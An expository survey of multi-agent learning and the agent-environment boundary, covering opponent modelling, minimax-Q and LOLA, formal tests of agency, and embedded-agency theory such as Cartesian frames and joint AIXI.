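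The player would have no such problem if its opponent did not change. Malenfant shows that if the others' strategies depend only on the current state and stay fixed throughout an episode (one full run of the task), averaging over their actions gives every strategy of the player the same expected reward as in the full game. When the others learn between episodes, the player faces a series of different MDPs, even though the game as a whole is stationary.

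How long a learned pattern remains useful depends on how fast the other agents learn. Malenfant considers patterns that occur in most successful attempts at a task, such as finding a key before reaching a door. Suppose half of all attempts succeed at first, each attempt has at most 10 steps, and the share of successes containing the pattern is 20 percentage points above the player's threshold. If each update changes the other agent's action probabilities by at most 0.001, the pattern will stay above the threshold for at least 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 10) = 10 updates, provided the player doesn't change its own strategy. If the other agent learns half as fast, the guarantee covers 20 updates.

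In two experiments with 64 runs each, the loss of such patterns predicted that performance would soon fail. The evidence is much weaker for partners that had themselves learned, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight pairings.

Treating an agent as noise can also waste information when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game with two doors, where opening the one that hides a prize gives a reward of 10 and opening the one that hides a tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. A lone player who hears two growls from the left is 97% sure that the tiger is there, so opening the right door is worth about 6.7. If another agent opens a door in a fifth of the rounds, and each opening places the tiger at random again, the same two growls make the player only 95% sure, and opening the right door is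 worth about 4.8. A player that models the other agent can listen for creaking doors and revise its estimate of how often they open, whereas in the MDP or POMDP this estimate is a fixed part of the transition rule.

### Preparing for the worst opponent

Littman adapted Q-learning to handle changing opponents and called the method minimax-Q. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Minimax-Q instead estimates a value for each combination of the two players' actions in each state, then chooses the probabilities of its own actions that give the best result against the opponent that would hurt it most.

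Littman tested both methods in a simple game of soccer on a grid of 20 squares. Each learned for a million steps, either against an opponent that moved at random or against another learner of the same kind. He then froze each resulting strategy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table shows the percentage of games that each frozen strategy won:

| | Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random moves | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
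|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against random moves** | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| **Against a hand-written strategy** | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| **Against its own challenger** | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Q-learners did well against random moves but never won against an opponent that had learned to beat them. This was largely because Q-learning is designed to find a deterministic strategy, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q strategies should in theory have won about half their games against opponents that had learned to beat them, but they had not finished learning.

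The result against the hand-written strategy shows that Q-learners can do better than minimax-Q against some opponents. Littman attributed one Q-learner's high score to luck. In the prisoner's dilemma, preparing for the worst opponent means always defecting, which rules out mutual cooperation.

### Influencing what the other learns

Instead of protecting itself against a changing opponent, a player can try to influence how the opponent changes. Suppose that the player cooperates with probability c after the opponent cooperates and with probability d after it defects, while the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gives the other player 2 more, and defecting always earns a player 1 more for itself. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

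2[qc + (1 − q)d] + (1 − q).

This changes at a rate of 2(c − d) − 1 as q rises. The opponent learns to cooperate if c exceeds d by more than one half, and to defect otherwise.

The player's average payoff is 2q + 1 − [qc + (1 − q)d]. If the player treats q as fixed, lowering c and d always seems to raise its payoff, so it learns to defect unconditionally. The opponent then learns to defect too.

Now suppose the player expects the opponent's next update to change q by 0.1 × [2(c − d) − 1]. If q is 0.2 and both c and d are 0.5, q will fall to 0.1. Raising c by 0.01 lowers the player's payoff by about 0.001 because the player cooperates more, but it makes q 0.002 higher than it would have been, which adds about 0.004. Raising d by 0.01 would lower the payoff by about 0.013, because it also discourages the opponent from cooperating. So the player raises c and lowers d, which makes its strategy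 more like tit for tat.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, LOLA (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*). They reported that two LOLA learners learned to play tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas two learners that ignored each other's learning learned to defect. A learner that looks only one update ahead can still be short-sighted. If q were 0.9 in the example, the player would lower c, because the immediate gain would exceed the benefit from the opponent's next update.

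Meulemans and colleagues list several later methods of this kind, published up to 2024, and object that these methods often implicitly assume that the other agents do not use them. In the example, the player assumes that the opponent simply moves towards a higher payoff. An opponent that was also trying to influence the player might cooperate more for that reason, so the predicted change in q would be wrong. If the player allows for this, the opponent can allow for the player's adjustment, and so on.

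Interactive POMDPs have the same difficulty, because an agent at any level assumes that the others are at lower levels. Two level-3 agents would each underestimate the other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that such agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Adding levels also takes a lot of computation. With ten models at each level, a level-3 agent has to solve on the order of a thousand POMDPs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by representing beliefs with a limited number of random samples, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible strategies.

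In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues introduced agents that use Bayes' rule to predict how other agents will change. Like other Bayesian players, these agents need a grain of truth, so they face the same problem of finding a suitable hypothesis class. The researchers consider learning in games that mix cooperation and conflict an unsolved problem, and note that the most impressive results in multi-agent reinforcement learning come from purely competitive or purely cooperative games.

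### Control as the criterion

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually part of its environment. So is the calculation of its rewards, because an agent that could set its own rewards would no longer have a definite task. This boundary depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to complete its task, as a person may with a Rubik's cube.

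By this rule, an action is only what the agent can decide by itself. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* gives the example of an agent that controls whether it orders 12 rolls of paper but not whether it receives them, because the shop could have run out.

The rule leaves some freedom about where to put the line. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. They say that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines where the line falls. A single robot can contain several agents, and the decisions of one can form part of another's environment. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can also move as an agent gains control and understanding.

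An opponent is always on the environment's side of the line, because the player may influence what it does but cannot decide it. Interactive POMDPs similarly assume that a player can affect another agent's mind only by altering something that agent observes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi regard this as part of what makes the other agent autonomous. But a player cannot decide the weather either, so this criterion puts opponents and weather on the same side of the line, and telling them apart requires some other test of agency.

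### What changes when the line moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where we draw the line between agent and environment can affect important conclusions, even if the line is partly a matter of choice. For example, a program that plays a video game often shrinks the image on the screen before processing it. The program behaves the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the correct values of its actions may differ, because the full image can contain information that the smaller one lacks.

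Jiang's simplest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the agent's only hypothesis is that the action earns 0.5 on average in both.

| | The agent's input distinguishes A from B | The environment removes the difference first |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct value of the action** | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| **Is the hypothesis true?** | No | Yes |
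| **Average reward guaranteed by the standard theorem** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Actual average reward** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Realizability (here, having the correct values in the hypothesis class) therefore depends on how we describe the problem. Jiang develops an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees do not depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment, and it guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions.

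The expected reward of a fixed strategy doesn't depend on the line either, since we could measure it by running the strategy many times, but the best possible strategy does. Suppose a mismatcher chooses its side with a computer's random number generator. If the state includes the generator's internal settings, the matcher's best strategy is to compute each result in advance and win every round. Otherwise, no strategy wins more than half the rounds on average. In the extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the initial state determines every later chance event. An expert with such knowledge may be useless as a teacher, because it can succeed without learning anything that would help an agent without that knowledge.

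Jiang also proves that no finite amount of ordinary data can always establish whether realizability holds. If there are so many possible situations that none occurs twice, an agent that sees a 1 in one and a 0 in another cannot tell whether the results are random or follow a complicated rule. His examples concern data processing, but a player that uses the whole history of a game as its state has the same problem. It never sees the opponent respond to the same history twice, so without further assumptions it cannot tell a coin toss from a complicated deterministic strategy. In a simulation, the player could return to an earlier state and see whether the opponent does the same thing again, but it usually cannot do this with a real opponent.

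## What makes something an agent and not part of the environment?

A player cannot use control alone to tell which parts of its surroundings are agents. Markov games and interactive POMDPs separate agents from the environment only because the modeller lists the agents in advance.

This list affects what a player should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. A pursuer with a gun tries to predict which bridge the fugitive will choose and waits there, so any predictable choice is fatal. The fugitive does best to choose at random, with probabilities of about 30%, 33% and 37%, and survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. If instead an automatic gun covered the first bridge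 and nobody was trying to predict the fugitive's choice, the fugitive would do best to take the second bridge, with a 90% chance of survival.

Researchers have proposed several tests for agency. A thermostat, a chess program and a firm that sets prices are useful cases to try them on, because we can describe each either as pursuing a goal or as following a rule.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can also predict its behaviour from physics (the physical stance) or from what the system is for (the design stance). On this view, a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance.

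*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. With a thermostat, "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance does better for a game-playing computer. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without looking ahead, and a mechanical description would mostly be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The same is true of a similar chess program, and of a firm if "it maximizes profit" predicts its prices better than an account of what each employee does.

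How well the stance predicts depends partly on who is predicting. Someone with a copy of the chess program and a fast computer could predict every move by running the code, without considering the program's goals.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs x and outputs y. Let M_d(y | x) be the probability of these outputs averaged over many mechanical descriptions, or "devices", and let M_g(y | x) be the average over agents with different goals. These agents usually take the best action for their goal but sometimes make mistakes. If the observer starts by considering "agent" and "device" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

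P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible contexts. If it is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

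| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

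The fifth result depends on the observer's hypothesis class. For this path, Orseau and colleagues included agents that can switch goals. Without them, the agent score was 92.1, and the observer would have taken the triangle for a device. In the last row, the formula makes "device" 92% likely only because it has no third option. A model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either. The researchers chose the paths to illustrate the method, so these results provide little evidence of how reliable it would be with unfamiliar systems.

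The choice of devices also matters, because if every program counts as a device, some devices plan towards a goal, just as an agent does. If adding a planner to a program takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs, which weakens this effect.

The formula cannot distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same outputs. The thermostat is roughly such a case, and a firm can be one too. Suppose a firm loses 3% of its sales for every 1% it adds to its price. Its profit is highest when it charges 1.5 times its unit cost, whatever that cost is. A clerk who always adds 50% to the cost would set the same prices as a manager who maximizes profit.

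### Changing what the actions do

One way to tell the clerk from the manager is to change the customers. If they become less sensitive to price, so that the firm loses only 2% of its sales for every 1% increase in price, the most profitable price is twice the cost. A manager who knows this will raise the price, but the clerk will still add 50% to the cost.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so may count something as an agent when it suits a purpose only by luck. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

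Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3.

The diagram for this example has two rows. The lower row shows a single trial, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its reward. The upper row has a node for the rule behind each of these three variables: how the mouse chooses, how often it slips, and where the cheese tends to be. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, the mouse starts choosing left, so an arrow runs from the cheese rule to the choice rule. If they instead make the ice so slippery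 that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, it also starts choosing left, so another arrow runs from the slipping rule to the choice rule.

The method for finding agents has three steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Mark an arrow between two rules if it passes two checks. The response must persist when the first rule's variable no longer affects anything else, and it must stop when the second rule's variable no longer affects anything else.
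3. For each marked arrow, label the variable at its start a goal and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and goals that marked arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese rule passes both checks. The first check changes nothing, because the reward affects nothing else in the diagram. It passes the second because a mouse whose choice had no effect on its position would stop responding to where the cheese is. The arrow from the slipping rule fails the first check, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position no longer affected its reward, so the position is only a means to the reward. The method finds one agent, whose decision is which way to go and whose goal is the reward.

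The outcome often depends on whether we count a system's makers as part of it:

| System | Change in what its actions do | Does its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| **Installed thermostat** | The heater now cools the room | No |
| **Thermostat and its designers** | The same, and the designers know in advance | Yes |
| **Chess program with a fixed network** | The player who is checkmated now wins | No |
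| **Chess program and its training** | The same, and the program trains again | Yes |
| **Firm that always adds 50% to cost** | Customers become less sensitive to price | No |
| **Firm that maximizes profit** | The same, and the firm knows | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The test also requires that a system can find out about the change. A chess program that searches ahead using a list of rules would adapt to new rules if someone gave it a new list, but not if they told only its human opponent about them.

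Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent plays a best response in every situation, so the proof doesn't cover players who are still learning about one another. The method can also fail when agents share a goal, such as a robot and the human it is helping, because it treats them as a single agent.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

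The method needs a list of variables to start from. If the list leaves out a goal but includes something that leads to it, the method labels that thing as the goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every test of agency relies on choices of this kind, which together they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each needs such a choice:

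- **It has a boundary.** A person who feels their way with a stick may or may not count as including the stick.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** Whether it is depends on which causal variables we consider, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- **It has a goal.** We can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
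- **It adapts.** A chess program with a fixed network plays different moves in different positions, but always the same move in the same position. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they have not formally defined a reference frame or proved their claim. (Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames give a mathematical treatment of the boundary.) The argument works well for borderline cases, but it does not show that every system's status changes with the frame. For two of the four conditions, they claim only that the answer varies for some or many systems. A person might count as an agent in every frame anyone would seriously use.

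The choice of frame need not be arbitrary either. A homeowner with a faulty heater needs to know what the installed thermostat will do, while a rival manufacturer needs to know what the thermostat's designers will do next. Each question determines what to include in the frame, and an experiment could then answer the question.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that a view of this kind makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, yet observers who agree on that get the same speed. The objection has more force against Orseau and colleagues' probability, which also depends on the observer's prior. The 2026 paper instead looks for features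 that every agent must have, starting with a way to sense and process outside information. This excludes the rock but not the thermostat, which has a thermometer.

### Who are the players of game theory?

Philosophers of economics have a similar debate about the players themselves. Ross (2012) writes in *The Economic Agent* that early economists such as William Stanley Jevons thought of the economic agent as the side of a human being that consumes material goods. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson and others removed the psychology and worked from observable demand. Ross argues that the agent that remains is a reference point for a utility function and need not correspond to one human body. Critics such as Amartya Sen and John Davis object that such agents lack important human qualities. Ross replies that nobody tells physicists to stop modelling fields and go back to rocks and tables.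 This is a good defence of abstraction, but it does not establish whether a particular person or firm has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to describe.

In *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, Hofmeyr and Ross (2019) count behaviour as a choice if incentives can influence it, whether or not any reasoning takes place. This test would exclude a thermostat, because a higher electricity price may change what a firm does but has no effect on the thermostat. If consistency were enough, the thermostat might qualify as an agent, because it always moves the room towards the same temperature.

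Hofmeyr and Ross point out that the agents in many economic models are firms, households, governments or teams. A firm's preferences can depend on how its members influence one another. In their example, a board must vote on a risky takeover. If the chair sends out the risk analysis before the meeting, the directors may arrive with settled opinions. If the chair presents it at the meeting, they can watch one another's reactions and adjust their views, so the vote may turn out differently.

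People can also switch between acting as individuals and acting as a team. In Sandroni's coordination game, standard theory gives the players no reason to choose top and left, although both get a higher payoff there than in any other equilibrium. The economist Michael Bacharach suggested that people ask "what should we do?", find the best combination of actions and do their part in it. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that this is rational for players who identify with the group. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants the highest total payoff for the team will cooperate.

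On this view, two people can be two players in one situation and a single player in another. Kenton and colleagues consider it an error that their method merges the human and the robot, but a theorist of team agency might consider it correct. Hofmeyr and Ross doubt that people usually form teams by reasoning, partly because children as young as 14 months help adults with tasks without being offered a reward.

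### Opponent or mechanism?

A player deciding what it is facing does not need to settle these debates. Its best response depends only on its subjective environment, so it should act the same way if "opponent" and "mechanism" imply the same environment. For example, the best response to a person who plays grim trigger is also the best response to a machine programmed to play it. Sometimes a player can even ignore agents it knows about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each firm in a perfectly competitive market can treat the others as passive features of its environment.

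The label matters when the two hypotheses make different predictions about actions the player has not tried. Suppose the other side has defected in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. It may be a machine that always defects, or an opponent with the usual payoffs who considers only the current round. Both hypotheses predict the past perfectly, so more rounds like these will not separate them. Now suppose the player can make a binding promise to pay 1.5 whenever the other side cooperates. The machine would ignore the promise. The opponent would do better by cooperating, and the player could then defect and get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 instead of 1. If making the promise costs 0.1, it is worth making when the probability of facing an opponent is above 20%. The same promise would be justified against a machine programmed to cooperate for payment, so the decision depends on how the other side responds to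 the promise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, while game theory treats them as the result of other agents' reasoning. Thinking about an opponent's reasoning is useful because a player who knows the opponent's goal can predict its behaviour in many new situations. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, an observer who watches a device in one context learns nothing about the other 23, whereas an agent's goal determines its best move from every square. But if the player is wrong about the goal, its predictions may be wrong in many situations.

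A player may need to treat the same opponent as a mechanism in the short run and as an agent in the long run. Someone who finds a weakness in a chess program can exploit it game after game, because the program does not change. But its developers may notice the losses and fix the weakness in the next version.

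## Is it a mistake to place the agent outside the world it models?

However a player classifies its opponents, it normally has no hypotheses about its own strategy, its memory or the machinery that runs them. Real agents are made of atoms like everything else, so some researchers think this dualism between agent and environment is a mistake.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the case in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. None of this is true of Emmy. Her situation breaks several assumptions of the standard theory, and most of them would fail even if she were alone:

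| Fact about a real agent | Assumption that fails | Does it take a second agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It is smaller than its world | One of its hypotheses describes the world completely (realizability) | No |
| It consists of the same parts as its world | It never has to reason about itself | No |
| The world can change it | Its strategy stays in force whatever happens | No |
| Others can model or copy it | The world reacts only to what it does | Yes |

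The first row concerns storage, since no brain or computer can hold a full description of a universe that includes it. In matching pennies, by contrast, realizability failed even for players with unlimited memory, and the failure required an opponent. In the last row, an opponent that reads the agent's program can respond to what the agent would do before the agent acts.

### Five dollars or ten

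Reasoning about oneself can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. To find the expected payoff given that it takes the $5, it would have to divide by zero.

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own program and searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. We might expect it to find nothing, but it does find a proof:

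1. Suppose that a proof exists. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. So is the second half, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, we can prove the statement itself.

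The agent therefore takes the $5, and more time to think only makes this more certain. Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect turning right to go badly, because it would then be malfunctioning, and so keep turning left. Occasionally trying each action on purpose works better, if the agent plays similar games often enough to learn from the results.

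Alexei cannot make these mistakes, because his action is an input to the game rather than a fact within it. Dualism therefore protects an agent from them, and the example is an argument against dualism only if we need agents to know this much about themselves.

### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent inside the world in two steps. They first move its program and memory into the environment. In each round the current program proposes a successor, but the environment determines which program comes next, so it can alter or erase the agent. A separate computer of unlimited power still runs the program. The second step removes that computer, and the environment carries out the agent's computations.

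Let πₜ be the agent's program in round t, and let ρ give the probability of each possible next program, given all the earlier ones. The value of a history of programs is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where u is the utility of the history so far, γₜ is the weight of round t, and the sum covers every possible πₜ. The formula contains no actions or observations, because everything the agent does, sees or remembers is a change in π. All that remains to choose is the first program, π₁, whose length has a limit. The best agent is the first program with the highest value.

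One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. Since the heart may drift away from the original square, it soon becomes unclear where the agent ends. Orseau and Ring accept this, and remark that πₜ may be only a window onto the part of the world the utility depends on.

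When the environment contains the agent's program, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. A dualistic environment could not do this, because it would have to respond in the same way to two agents for as long as they acted alike.

The definition ranks programs from outside the world, so it avoids the puzzles of self-reference that a program inside the world still has to deal with. MIRI announced in 2014 that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares had found a problem for self-modifying agents inside the world. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may put off an important task forever, for example by leaving it each day to the next day's version, which it trusts to do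 it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, object that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the first program, π₁, makes a genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the world. Their formula therefore describes an embedded agent from the standpoint of whoever chooses π₁, but treats that chooser as outside the world.

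### Predicting actions and observations together

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's actions and observations but uses the same hypotheses to explain both. AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities for what it will observe after each action, but not for the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, in which each hypothesis generates the whole history, including the agent's actions. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action.

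Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent shows heads 90% of the time and always earns 1. Under the second, it shows heads 10% of the time and always earns 0. A dualistic agent ignores the forecasts of its own behaviour and expects 0.5 from either side. An agent that reasons like joint AIXI expects

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

from heads and 0.1 from tails. It shows heads, although neither hypothesis lets its choice affect the reward. Wyeth and Hutter call this a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an act counts as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what happens.

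Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequence of actions, the probability that these beliefs give to the rewards so far shrinks to zero as the game goes on. AIXI's own beliefs keep this probability above a fixed positive number, because its prior gives some weight to this environment. Moving from AIXI's prior to the joint one can therefore lose a grain of truth. They conjecture that AIXI's prior also misses some things that the joint one captures.

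Normalizing the universal prior solves part of the problem. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another symbol. Dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. With this correction, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

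The negative theorem considers only the worst possible sequence of actions, which no program can compute and joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They assume the worst because joint AIXI's own choices come from outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues point out that even if the agent's hypotheses could describe the environment, they may not be able to describe the history that joint AIXI and the environment produce together. So a single agent can lose realizability just by including itself in what it models. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles solve this neatly, though only for agents with unlimited computing power.

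Another of their results helps a defender of dualism. Suppose each hypothesis pairs a program for the agent with a program for the environment, and the prior treats the two as independent. The agent then predicts its own actions, but its predictions of what follows them are essentially AIXI's. In the example, this prior would combine each tendency to show heads with each level of reward, giving four equally likely hypotheses. Showing heads would no longer be evidence about the reward, so the agent would again expect 0.5 from either side. A dualistic agent can therefore be predictable and part of the physical world, but its predictions are right only if its behaviour carries no information about the rest of the world apart from the effects of that behaviour.

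### More than one way to draw the line

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep the line between agent and environment but treat it as one of many ways to divide up the same possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives one possible world for each pair. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* begins with an agent who may carry an umbrella on a day when it may rain:

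| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | wet day, with umbrella | dry day, with umbrella |
| **No umbrella** | wet day, without umbrella | dry day, without umbrella |

An agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another prevents it, whatever the environment does. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. An agent observes a fact if its choice can depend on that fact. This means that for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. This agent can't observe the rain, because neither row is the option "take an umbrella only if it rains".

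The same four worlds fit other frames:

| Agent's options | Environments | What the agent controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella or no umbrella | Rain or sun | The umbrella | Nothing |
| Always, never, only in rain, only in sun | Rain or sun | The umbrella, and whether it suits the weather | The weather |
| All four worlds | One | Everything | Nothing |
| One | All four worlds | Nothing | Everything |

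The third row treats the person and the weather as a single agent, and the fourth describes a powerless bystander. The bystander counts as observing everything because its only option is trivially suitable for any condition.

In any frame with at least one possible environment, the agent cannot both control and observe the same fact. If it could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella, it could adopt the plan "carry an umbrella if I am not carrying one, and otherwise don't", which contradicts itself. The program that queried a reflective oracle about its own output and did the opposite had the same structure, but there the oracle could avoid the contradiction by answering at random.

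With frames, we can also say precisely what happens when we move a player into the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players together form an agent that has four options, and nothing outside it influences the result. If we move the column player's choice into the environment, the row player has two options and faces two possible environments, as in the usual table. Garrabrant and colleagues call the row player a subagent of the pair. They also treat a person who has made a commitment as a subagent of their earlier self, who was still free to choose.

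A frame can include worlds where the agent never exists. If a meteor may strike before the agent is born, we add a column in which both rows lead to the same world. Strictly speaking, the agent then controls nothing, because it can't prevent the meteor, but it still controls the umbrella if we assume there is no meteor.

The theory assumes that an agent is free to choose among its options, and the 2021 paper leaves probabilities to later work. So although the theory shows that the boundary is not unique, it doesn't explain how a physical process comes to have options or which frame an agent should use.

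### Does deciding exclude predicting?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it reasons about what it will do while it is still deciding. Decades earlier, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options.

Those who place the agent outside the world it models had support from Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, in which states have probabilities and consequences have utilities. An act has no probability, only an expected utility calculated from those probabilities and utilities. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, stresses that acts, states and consequences are not different kinds of things. The same fact can be an act in one decision and a state in another. Whether Ann takes an umbrella is an act when Ann decides, and a state when Bob decides whether to bring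 a spare for her. On this view, the line between agent and environment reflects the roles that facts play in a decision, so physical agents can use it without believing that they stand outside the world.

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent is never certain which option it will choose, and the strong thesis is that it assigns no probability to choosing any of them.

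Levi argues from the weak thesis to the strong one with a bet. Suppose that option a is worth 10 to an agent and option b is worth 6. Someone offers the agent a bet that costs P and pays 5 if it chooses a. The agent now has four combinations to choose from:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose a** | 15 − P | 10 |
| **Choose b** | 6 − P | 6 |

At any price below 5, the agent does best to take the bet and choose a, and at a price of 5 it loses nothing by doing so. It should therefore be willing to pay 5 for a chance of winning 5. If its probabilities are the rates at which it will bet, it must be certain that it will choose a. But then, by the weak thesis, b was never an available option. The same argument would remove every inferior option, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that the agent should not assign probabilities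 to its own choices.

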